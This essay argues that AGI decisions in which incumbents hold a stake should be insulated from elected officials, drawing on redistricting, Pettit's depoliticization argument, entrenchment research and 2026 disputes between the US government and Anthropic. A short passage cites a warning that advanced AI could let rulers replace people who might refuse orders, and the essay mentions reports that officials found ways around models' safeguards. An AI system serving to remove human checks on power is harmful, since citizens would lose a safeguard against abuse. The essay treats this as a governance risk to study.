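# Incumbent self-interest as a reason to remove AGI decisions from electoral politics

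## Decisions about AGI and what it means to insulate them from elections

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary slightly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) requires parity with humans in all cognitive areas, while *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work. For questions of government, this difference matters less than the fact that companies and public officials are already making the relevant decisions. They now decide how to handle "frontier" models, the most capable AI systems of the day, and unless the rules change, they will also decide about AGI.

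Some of those people hold elected office or answer to someone who does. A decision about AI may help or hurt an incumbent (a person or party in elected office with an interest in keeping it) at the next election. This creates a conflict of interest, because private or party gain could bias a decision owed to the public. Democracies have long faced such a conflict in drawing electoral districts, and many have responded by taking the job away from politicians.

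Redistricting is the redrawing of district boundaries to reflect population changes. In the United States it follows the census, once a decade, and in most states the legislature controls it. Votes are counted by district, so whoever draws the lines can change how many seats a party wins with the same votes. Suppose a state has 500 voters in five districts of 100, and half of them oppose the party in power. That party can "pack" its opponents by putting 95 of them into each of two districts. The remaining 60, spread 20 to a district, lose the other three, so the party wins three of the five seats with half the votes. If opponents make up only a fifth of the electorate, the party does better to "crack" them, putting 20 in each district so that they have a majority in none. Ansolabehere and Kenny (2024), who study elections at Harvard, point out that legislators who draw the map shape a decade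 of election results, including their own. Legislators could also benefit from leaving the map alone. By the early 1960s, Alabama and Tennessee had not redrawn their districts for half a century.

### Degrees of insulation

Insulation means rules that stop elected officials from directing a decision or dismissing those who make it. Depoliticization means moving a decision from elected officials to a body at arm's length, which the legislature may set up, review or abolish. A legislature can depoliticize a decision but insulate it only weakly, for example by giving it to an agency whose head the president can dismiss at will.

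Advice is the weakest form of insulation. Several US states have advisory redistricting commissions, which propose maps that, as Ansolabehere and Kenny note, the legislature can ignore. A body has more power when it makes the decision itself and politicians must act to undo it. The US Congress can cancel a federal agency's new rule by joint resolution, but that takes a majority in both houses and normally the president's signature. Fixed tenure goes further by protecting the decision-makers as well as their decisions. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, and by law the president can remove them only for cause. The Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned how far Congress may protect the heads of other agencies in this way. Constitutional protection is the strongest form. Arizona and California wrote their redistricting commissions into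 their state constitutions, so the legislature cannot abolish them by an ordinary vote, and the commissions enact maps without its approval.

A body's power is separate from its membership. For redistricting, some states use what Ansolabehere and Kenny call politician commissions, made up of politicians and their appointees, typically with some balance between the parties. Such a commission may have real authority over the district map while its members still benefit from where the lines are drawn.

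### The decisions at issue

The most basic decision about a powerful AI system is whether a developer may train it, or release it once trained. So far, the US government has mostly asked for early access to new models. In an executive order, President Trump asked companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before public release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

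Someone must also decide who gets access to a model, and how much. Outside evaluators, for example, test models for dangerous abilities. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that these evaluators get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. The evaluators can therefore examine only what the company chooses to show them.

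Governments also buy and run AI systems, and someone has to choose the political standards those systems follow. In July 2025 Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limited federal agencies to language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Deciding who judges whether an answer is neutral therefore has some political value. In September 2026 Trump used the same power in a smaller way when he ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In US government usage, "Super Intelligence" now means AI.

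The use of AI by police, intelligence services and the military is the most sensitive of these matters. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly disputed the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bullock and colleagues explain why such limits would matter more with AGI. They use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to govern and society is strong enough to restrain it. AGI could push a country out of this corridor by giving the state unprecedented powers of surveillance and control, or by making private actors so capable that the state loses its authority over them.

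The last decision is how fast development should go. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining (the first large stage of building a model) of its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its makers intend). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier-advancing model in research meant to make later models more capable.

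*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of the delay such measures would produce. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue meanwhile. These are median results from one group's model, and the group thinks the second figure is slightly too low. Estimating how much delay a measure produces is a matter for experts. Deciding whether that delay is worth later medical advances or a smaller lead over China is a value judgment, and informed people differ on it because they weigh aims differently, not because they disagree about facts.

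### Who decides in late 2026

Company leaders make most of these decisions. Anthropic's delay was voluntary, and so is its waiting period. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the pace when his company was ahead in the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly agrees. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves in the essay that announced the delay. Executives therefore have a conflict of interest too, and taking AGI decisions away from politicians would be a poor solution if it simply left those decisions to executives.

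The president and cabinet have preferred agreements with AI companies to rules for them, and the vice president has publicly praised that preference, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

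In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) identifies Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader and lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Force has almost no insulation from electoral politics, because Clayton and Bessent serve at the president's pleasure and Vance won office on the president's ticket.

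The federal government has a technical office that assesses the safety of new models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its recent history illustrates weak insulation. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the center got a new director in April, and the administration fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the center has had only an acting head since. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration or the industry will influence the center's findings. Others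 expect that closeness to the president will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

Stanton describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill. States have moved first. California, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. People disagree about whether a federal law should override such state rules, and Lotz quotes Amodei's view that it should mostly set minimum standards that states may exceed.

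### Proposals for new public powers

Most of the serious proposals of 2026 would give someone outside the AI companies more influence, but they differ over whether that outsider could block a model's deployment. In June, OpenAI proposed an evaluator without that power. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime, like the one for aircraft, in which the government would have it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as the sharpest difference between the two proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits the power to models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm and warns against making regulatory power too broad.

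In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different approach, a standards body patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. US brokerage firms fund and run that authority, which regulates them under government supervision. AI companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of doing business in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan modeled on the same authority, with Bessent involved. Such a body would be somewhat independent of elected officials but rather close to the firms. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated, and they want only neutral sources to fund the standards themselves.

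Amodei has since gone further than Anthropic's June proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower gains in capability. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, sets out five principles for legislation and rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. It would let the government block a frontier model's training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. It would also bar companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially.

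Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process around the blocking power, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can eliminate contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather the government made them than the companies. The less the evidence settles these calls, the more room an official has to serve the incumbent's interest by favoring a friendly company or holding back an unfriendly one.

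The most sweeping bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the most advanced development until the department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. The bill would also ban "artificial superintelligence" outright. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define the term to include systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would cover AGI as well. Of the proposed arrangements, this one would insulate decisions from elections the least, because a member of the president's cabinet would make them and a board of outside experts would only advise. The bill was unlikely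 to pass the Republican Congress, and it had not become law by early December 2026.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers a more distant possibility, in which the US government takes over AGI development and runs it as a single project. In her design, Congress would authorize a board of technical experts to approve or refuse the training of each new model. Her scheme gives experts more control over a decision than any of the others, although the government would still directly control the project as a whole.

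Most of these plans would put more power over AI within reach of whoever wins the next election. Many democracies stopped letting politicians draw electoral districts because politicians benefit from where the boundaries go. Does the same reasoning apply to decisions about AGI, which incumbents could use for partisan or personal advantage? And can a conflict of interest justify insulating a decision from elections even when it depends on values rather than expertise?

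## The argument from conflict of interest

The argument for taking some AGI decisions away from elected officials has five premises:

1. Some decisions about AGI affect incumbents' own hold on office, or their wealth.
2. That stake biases their judgment of what is best for the public.
3. Elections do not reliably correct the bias, because the decision itself can weaken voters' power to punish it.
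4. An insulated body would be less biased.
5. The public gains more from a less biased decision than it loses by giving up electoral control.

Therefore, a democracy should insulate those decisions from elected officials.

The conclusion covers only decisions in which incumbents have a stake, so most AI policy could stay with politicians. The argument also doesn't depend on officials lacking expertise, because an official who understood AI perfectly would still have the conflict of interest.

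### Pettit's case for arm's-length bodies

The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a general version of this argument in *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004). He starts from the legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, that no one should be judge in their own cause. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, and nobody has to prove that the shares would have swayed the ruling. Pettit applies the maxim to politicians, arguing that even officials who have the community's interests at heart will respond to their own or their party's interest in re-election. If a decision affects that interest, the public cannot rely on them to consider only the common good.

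Pettit's model case is the electoral commission, which draws boundaries and decides how many representatives each area gets. A commission works under strict guidelines that all sides of politics have had to accept, and it must justify its decisions in public. If its reasons are poor, it faces an outcry. Pettit adds that the arrangement spares representatives many fruitless battles.

Parliament keeps what Pettit calls "hands-off control", meaning that it has ultimate power over the commission but does not steer its decisions. His 2001 article *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government* had already specified that political control becomes a problem when it is hands-on and reaches into areas where representatives have personal or party interests at stake.

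Hands-off control has a weakness that Pettit does not discuss. A majority that dislikes a commission's decision can overrule or abolish the commission, and often little except public embarrassment will stop it. According to an explainer from the Harvard Kennedy School, the Texas legislature redrew the state's congressional districts in the summer of 2025 at President Trump's urging, with the explicit goal of adding five Republican seats. "It's out in the open," the political scientist Shaun Bowler told UC Riverside (2025). Texas had no independent commission to overrule, but the episode suggests that publicity alone is a weak deterrent.

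Pettit wants to extend the model beyond elections, starting with spending in marginal seats, which either party could win. Governments favor these seats, or at least people assume they do. In 2001 Gary Humphries, the head of Canberra's local government, remarked that the city had done very well in the federal budget considering it had no marginal seats. Nobody commented on the remark, which Pettit takes as a sign of how widely people expect governments to look after their own party. He suggests a commission that would review and approve large expenditures in constituencies where marginality exceeds a set level.

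Pettit's proposal on criminal sentencing goes further. However well a lenient system works, sooner or later someone who got a light sentence will commit a horrific crime that prison would have prevented. A politician can then win votes by demanding harsher sentences, whether or not they would reduce crime. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a crime Willie Horton committed while on furlough from a Massachusetts prison, although the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. In New South Wales, parties competed to look tough until the state was reportedly imprisoning offenders at twice the rate of Victoria, with no discernible effect on crime. Pettit would have parliament appoint a commission of experts and representatives of the public to set sentencing guidelines and judge changes by their total costs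 and benefits. He considers this democratic because he understands democracy as government by reasons the public shares, not as the expression of a collective will.

These cases differ more than Pettit allows. A gerrymander helps the politicians who draw it whatever voters think of the map, whereas a tough sentencing law helps them only because voters like it. Elections are supposed to reward politicians for pleasing voters. If every vote-winning choice counted as a conflict of interest, elected officials could decide almost nothing.

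The argument's first premise must therefore be limited to decisions that benefit incumbents whether or not the public approves of them. Drawing electoral boundaries clearly qualifies. Spending in marginal seats partly qualifies, because it pleases a few well-placed voters at everyone else's expense. Sentencing does not qualify, and Pettit's real worry there is about voters' judgment. The argument would also not cover an AGI rule that wins votes because people want it.

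### What incumbents stand to gain

An incumbent may gain money, a safer seat or more power for the party. These interests often coincide, but each needs its own remedy.

The most familiar conflict of interest is financial. An official who owns shares in an AI company gains if the government treats that company well, and will keep gaining after leaving office. Selling the shares mostly removes the conflict. An official's interest in winning elections has no equally simple remedy.

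Redistricting provides clear examples of the other two interests. Kang's *De-Rigging Elections* describes a 2001 deal between California's Republicans and Democrats to draw a map that protected both parties' incumbents. A Republican consultant boasted that it "basically does away with the need for elections". In 2004, none of the state's 153 congressional and legislative seats changed party. The deal served politicians' interest in keeping office without helping either party against the other.

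Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts for partisan gain in 2003, after winning control of the legislature the year before. A valid map was already in place, and no law required a new one. Partisan aims can even conflict with incumbents' interest in keeping their seats, because a party that wants as many seats as possible has to spread its supporters thinly, which makes some of its members less safe.

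This affects how an insulated body should be designed. A panel with equal numbers from each party, deciding by majority vote, would probably have blocked the Texas map but might have approved California's. Term limits remove an official's interest in keeping a seat, but not loyalty to the party that will fill it next. A bipartisan panel for AGI decisions would likewise offer little protection if incumbents in both parties wanted the same thing, such as an AI tool that helped them against challengers.

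The conflict also outlasts any particular incumbent. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models a government that adopts AI-assisted administrative procedures and a successor who inherits them and may try to undermine them, openly or covertly. The main risk it identifies is that reforms meant to make administration easier to inspect can also make it easier to manipulate after power changes hands. An incumbent who does not intend to misuse the system may still build one that is useful to a successor who does. Assessing the first premise therefore requires considering the interests of future officeholders as well as current ones.

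### How a decision can weaken the voters' check

Voters can correct a biased decision only if they find out about it, care enough to change their votes and still have the power to remove whoever made it. Entrenchment, in which incumbents use their office to reduce the chance that voters will remove them, weakens the last condition.

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, use "entrenchment" for policies as well as politicians. For them, entrenchment requires some impediment that keeps a present majority from getting the change it wants, so a government that stays in power because voters still like it has not entrenched itself.

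The impediment may be formal, meaning that it lies in the rules of elections or lawmaking. Southern Democrats used poll taxes and literacy tests after Reconstruction to keep nearly all Black citizens from voting. Gerrymandering is a milder example. Levinson and Sachs cite evidence that, in recent decades, parties in full control of a state's government drew maps that gave them six percent more seats on average than they would have won under the other party's map.

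Ordinary policy can have the same effect, which Levinson and Sachs call functional entrenchment. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which tend to support Democrats. The law exempted all the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. It changed no election rules, but the Republican leader in the state senate said that, without the unions' money, President Obama would have a "much more difficult time getting elected". Functional entrenchment is the greater worry with AGI because few decisions about AI will look like election law.

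An incumbent can also change who the voters are. *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) studies James Michael Curley, a four-time mayor of Boston who drew his support from the city's poorer Irish residents. He used wasteful redistribution and inflammatory speeches to encourage richer citizens to leave, and he kept winning elections while Boston stagnated.

In their model, a mayor taxes members of a rival group and gives the money to his own, but some of it is wasted. The tax loses him votes because the rival group resents it and loses more than his own group gains. It also drives members of the rival group out of the city, which raises his supporters' share of the electorate. The policy helps him stay in office if people vote strongly along group lines, many opponents leave and the waste is not too great. A mayor who looks further ahead finds it more attractive, since he has longer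 to benefit from the new electorate. This result contradicts the common expectation among economists that patience makes rulers better. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the mayor cares only about holding office, however, and note that concern for the city's wealth would weaken the effect.

*Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) examines democratic backsliding, in which an incumbent government takes every opportunity to reduce citizens' ability to remove it by democratic means. Backsliding happens in steps, and the people it harms do not react in time. Luo and Przeworski find that in some cases citizens knowingly accept the erosion because they find the incumbent so appealing. In others, citizens oppose the incumbent so strongly that it can stay in power only by backsliding.

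Experiments also suggest that voters do little to punish their own party for winning unfairly. *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments* (Aarslew 2026) reports three survey experiments in which about 8,800 Americans read about a hypothetical election that a party had won either fairly or unfairly. When their own party had won through ballot fraud or misinformation, the share of partisans willing to vote for the other side rose by only about 6 percentage points, and for gerrymandering it rose by 2 points. In the last experiment, a news story about gerrymandering moved votes by 3 points if it came from an outlet friendly to the reader's party, and had no detectable effect if it came from a hostile one.

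Voters' support for their own party fell by 28 points on a 100-point scale after blatant fraud and by about 4 after gerrymandering. Aarslew concludes that parties cannot undermine elections with impunity because they risk alienating their base. But these were immediate reactions to imaginary events, and supporters who like the party less but still vote for it do not remove it from office. The most relevant result for the argument about AGI is that voters punished gerrymandering, the subtler abuse, less than fraud. An abuse involving a complicated AI system could be subtler still.

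Incumbents face other checks besides elections. Grillo et al., who review formal theories of backsliding, distinguish vertical constraints, which voters impose, from horizontal ones, which other institutions such as courts impose. A court might therefore block a biased AGI decision that voters had let stand. Incumbents also need soldiers and officials to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power, and warns that advanced AI could change this. If it did, voters would lose a safeguard that works both during and between elections.

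### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the premises fit together. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose an officeholder must choose the terms on which government agencies will use a powerful AI system. Option A opens the contract to any qualified company. Option B gives it to a company whose owner will help the officeholder's campaign. The officeholder cares about the public and about staying in office, and the payoff from each option is

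payoff = public value + 50 × chance of re-election.

A full swing from certain defeat to certain victory is therefore worth 50 units, and each percentage point is worth half a unit.

| Choice | Public value | Chance of re-election | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 35 |
| B, no punishment by voters | 7 | 58% | 36 |
| B, voters punish by 5 points | 7 | 53% | 33.5 |
| B with scrutiny blunted, voters punish by 1 point | 7 | 57% | 35.5 |

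If voters do not react, the officeholder picks B, although it is worse for the public by 3 units. A 5-point punishment from voters makes A the better choice for the officeholder. So far, elections work as they should, and no insulated body is needed.

Now suppose that B also reduces scrutiny, for instance because the contract keeps the system's test results secret. Fewer voters learn what happened, the punishment shrinks to 1 point, and the officeholder again chooses B. Giving up 3 units of public value makes sense for the officeholder only if it adds more than 6 points to the chance of re-election. B adds 8 before any punishment, so voters would have to take away more than 2 to prevent the choice, and they now take away only 1. Building a bridge badly does not usually make its faults harder to discover, which is why the third premise applies to some decisions and not to others.

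In this example, an officeholder who valued re-election at less than 37.5 units would choose A even if voters did not punish B, while one who valued it at more than 100 would choose B despite a 5-point punishment. Between those figures, the same person would choose A if voters could see enough to punish B, and would otherwise choose B.

### Whether an insulated body would do better

An insulated body with no stake in the election would compare 10 with 7 and choose A. The fourth premise relies on this reasoning, which assumes that the members have no other stake in the decision. They might own shares, hope for a job in the industry or owe their appointment to the officeholder. The performance of redistricting commissions is the obvious evidence on whether such bodies are less biased in practice.

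The fifth premise is harder to satisfy. Suppose that the insulated body usually chooses A but sometimes makes a mistake that leaves the public with only 2 units, and that voters can do nothing about it. If it errs a quarter of the time, the public gets 8 units on average, more than the 7 it would get from a biased officeholder. If it errs half the time, the public gets 6. Insulation is no longer worthwhile if the body errs more than three times in eight. Where voters punish well enough to make the officeholder choose A, an insulated body can only do worse. The fifth premise is therefore most plausible where the third is clearly true.

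Kang argues that insulating redistricting from self-interest also removes it from public engagement, scrutiny and accountability, which have value of their own. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule objects more broadly that impartiality is only one of the things a well-designed institution needs.

The premises also do not establish the conclusion, because *nemo iudex* rules out the interested party as judge without settling who should judge instead. Kang would keep redistricting in politics by requiring voters to approve each statewide map, which he expects would make parties compete for the median voter's approval. Pettit distrusts policymaking by referendum, because one majority can vote for lower taxes and others for higher spending on everything, even if each voter is consistent. That objection is strong against running a whole government by referendum but much weaker against a vote on a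 single map or AI law. An argument from conflict of interest to an insulated body has to show that the body would do better than both politicians and the electorate.

Incumbents can use an insulated body to entrench their policies. Levinson and Sachs observe that a coalition about to lose power can protect its policies by delegating them to a sympathetic agency. Suppose a governing party sets up an AGI board a month before an election it expects to lose, and fills it with allies on long terms. The board would be well insulated from the next government, so the conflict of interest would persist after the party left office.

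### Other reasons for delegating a decision

Legislatures delegate decisions for several reasons, and supporters of a new AI agency may cite all of them at once. It helps to ask which reasons would still apply if officials had no stake in the outcome.

Expertise would be a reason to remove AGI decisions from electoral politics. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) describes administrative agencies as expert bodies that legislatures create to solve specialized problems, and notes that the legislature then has to oversee people who know more than it does. Even a disinterested senator could not tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. But expertise cannot settle value-laden choices, and a conflict of interest can bias an official's value judgments as easily as technical findings.

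The usual reason for independent central banks is credible commitment, the ability to make a promise that others will believe. A government that promises low inflation will later be tempted to cut interest rates to boost the economy quickly. Businesses and workers foresee this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the promise fails. An independent bank makes the promise believable. Pettit treats central banks as a case of electoral interest, and an approaching election does strengthen the temptation. But in the standard economic account, even a government that cared only about the public would be tempted, because the boost would look worthwhile when the time came.

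The difference affects how firmly a body should be protected. Commitment works only if the arrangement is hard to undo, and Levinson (2011) looks at how legal and political arrangements become entrenched against opposition and change. Levinson and Sachs accept that there can be respectable reasons for entrenchment, such as protecting good policies from shortsighted decisions. A government that promised another country to limit AI development might need it. Addressing a conflict of interest requires only that the people who stand to gain do not make the decision, so a legislature could still change the body's mandate later by an open procedure.

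Pettit distinguishes the tyranny of the majority, in which majority interests prevail against reasons that everyone accepts, from the tyranny of the elite, in which insiders hide what they are doing and shape policy to benefit themselves. Minority protection addresses the first, and the argument from conflict of interest concerns the second. If most voters approved of using AI to watch an unpopular religious group, an official who obliged them might have no conflict of interest in the narrow sense, but the group would still need protection, most obviously by courts enforcing its rights.

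John Hart Ely made a closely related argument in constitutional law. As Doerfler and Moyn (2022) explain, Ely tried to show that many, if not most, beneficial interventions by judges were procedural, meaning that they preserved or improved the democratic process so that the people could make the substantive choices. Someone who applied this view to AGI would insulate from electoral politics the decisions that could damage the electoral process, such as whether a ruling party may use government AI systems against its opponents. Elected officials would still make decisions about how fast to automate offices or how to share the profits, however much they mattered.

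## What officeholders could gain from controlling advanced AI

The argument's first premise is that some decisions about AGI affect incumbents' hold on office or their wealth. This is harder to test than the similar claim about redistricting, which anyone can check by comparing how many seats a party wins under different maps. Officeholders might gain from AI in several ways, and the evidence for these ranges from court rulings to scenarios about technology that governments have not yet adopted.

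The table sorts these channels by the strength of the evidence. A channel is "observed" if officials have already used the power, whatever their motive. It is "plausible" if its main parts exist today but the evidence does not show an incumbent gaining from it, and "speculative" if it depends on AI taking over work that people still do.

| Channel | What an incumbent could gain | Status |
|---|---|---|
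| Punishing AI companies | Compliant suppliers and quieter critics | Observed, though the motive is in dispute |
| Government shares in technology companies | A success to campaign on | Shareholding observed, abuse plausible |
| Persuading voters | Votes | Plausible |
| Exploiting AI systems that check official decisions | Abuse that passes legal review | Plausible |
| Replacing people who might refuse orders | Escape from checks on power | Speculative |

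### Punishing a company that refuses

A government buys from AI companies and decides what they may sell, so its officials can hurt a company that displeases them. An incumbent gains if companies respond by changing what their models will do or by withholding criticism. The Trump administration took severe action against Anthropic twice in 2026, and these episodes are the most direct evidence about this kind of pressure.

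Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, meaning that the product could endanger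 the systems that rely on it. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he and Trump also accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic denied this and said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also said that the government was retaliating against it for its opinions on AI safety, and that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

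The administration had done much more than cancel a contract. Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, and Trump banned it across the government. Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently barred the administration from enforcing rules meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that Lin found the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech. Her ruling covered one of the two designations. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, she reasoned that the Pentagon could point to no credible threat and was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position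 in the contract talks.

On September 25 a federal appeals panel in Washington ruled two to one against the company and upheld the other designation. The majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for its national security conclusion, and it took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. It also rejected the retaliation claim.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, and the panel's decision stands in the meantime. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case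 Next?* (Morse, 2026), published that day, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, reasoning that it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The second episode began on June 12, three days after Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government issued an order under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, as Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. Anthropic then disabled the models for every customer, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

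The government cited national security. Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic complied but said the government's rationale was wrong. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The restrictions lasted 18 days. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted them on June 30 after a review.

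Reading the two episodes as one campaign against a company that had defied the administration requires inferring a motive that has not been established. Lin's ruling comes closest to establishing it, but Lin found retaliation for criticism, not an attempt to win votes, and the appeals court's majority saw no retaliation in the designation it reviewed. The evidence about the June order is even weaker. Officials with a real worry about weak safeguards might also have restricted the models quickly and relented after a review. A better test would be whether the government treats a friendlier company more gently when that company has the same contract limits or security flaws.

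The argument from conflict of interest does not require proof of motive, because under *nemo iudex*, the principle that no one should judge their own case, a stake in the decision is enough. Officials who choose the government's AI suppliers have a stake when a supplier criticizes them in public. They also have a legitimate job to do, since somebody must decide which software an army can rely on. If every official whom a contractor had criticized were disqualified, contractors could exclude officials they disliked by criticizing them.

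Both episodes are public because Anthropic resisted. If a company gave in quietly, there would be no lawsuit or headlines, and voters would never learn that its model had changed. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic warns that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but if the warning is right, most of the effect will be on other companies, and the public record will show only part of it.

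### The government as shareholder

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, making it the company's largest shareholder. *The Shareholder President*, an article in the *University of Illinois Law Review*, explains that the deal was unusual because no emergency prompted it, no law authorized it and the government set no date for selling. Trump had recently called for Intel's chief executive to resign over alleged ties to the Chinese government. He has since said he hopes for "many more cases like it" and has taken steps to acquire stakes in other companies.

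The US government has owned larger shares of companies before. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, it held 77.9 percent of the voting stock of the insurer AIG. But Congress had authorized those rescues and built in supervision, including a special inspector general and a panel that reported every thirty days. The government was also expected to sell its shares when the crisis passed, and it did.

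A government that owns part of a company regulates it but also wants the investment to do well, and the government's leaders want to win elections. *The Shareholder President* illustrates how these interests can conflict with an invented firm, ChemCo, whose cleaning product may cause cancer. The president has campaigned on the government's profitable stake in ChemCo. A few months before the election, a whistleblower tells the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies disclose to investors, that ChemCo has lied about the product's safety. The president orders the commission's chairman to drop the investigation or lose his job. The chairman gives in, and the truth stays hidden until after the election.

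Suppose the government owned a tenth of an AI developer, and a federal testing office found a dangerous flaw in the developer's new model a month before an election. Publishing the finding would lower the share price and embarrass the president. The federal center that tests models today has little protection from the White House, so it would struggle to resist pressure to withhold the finding.

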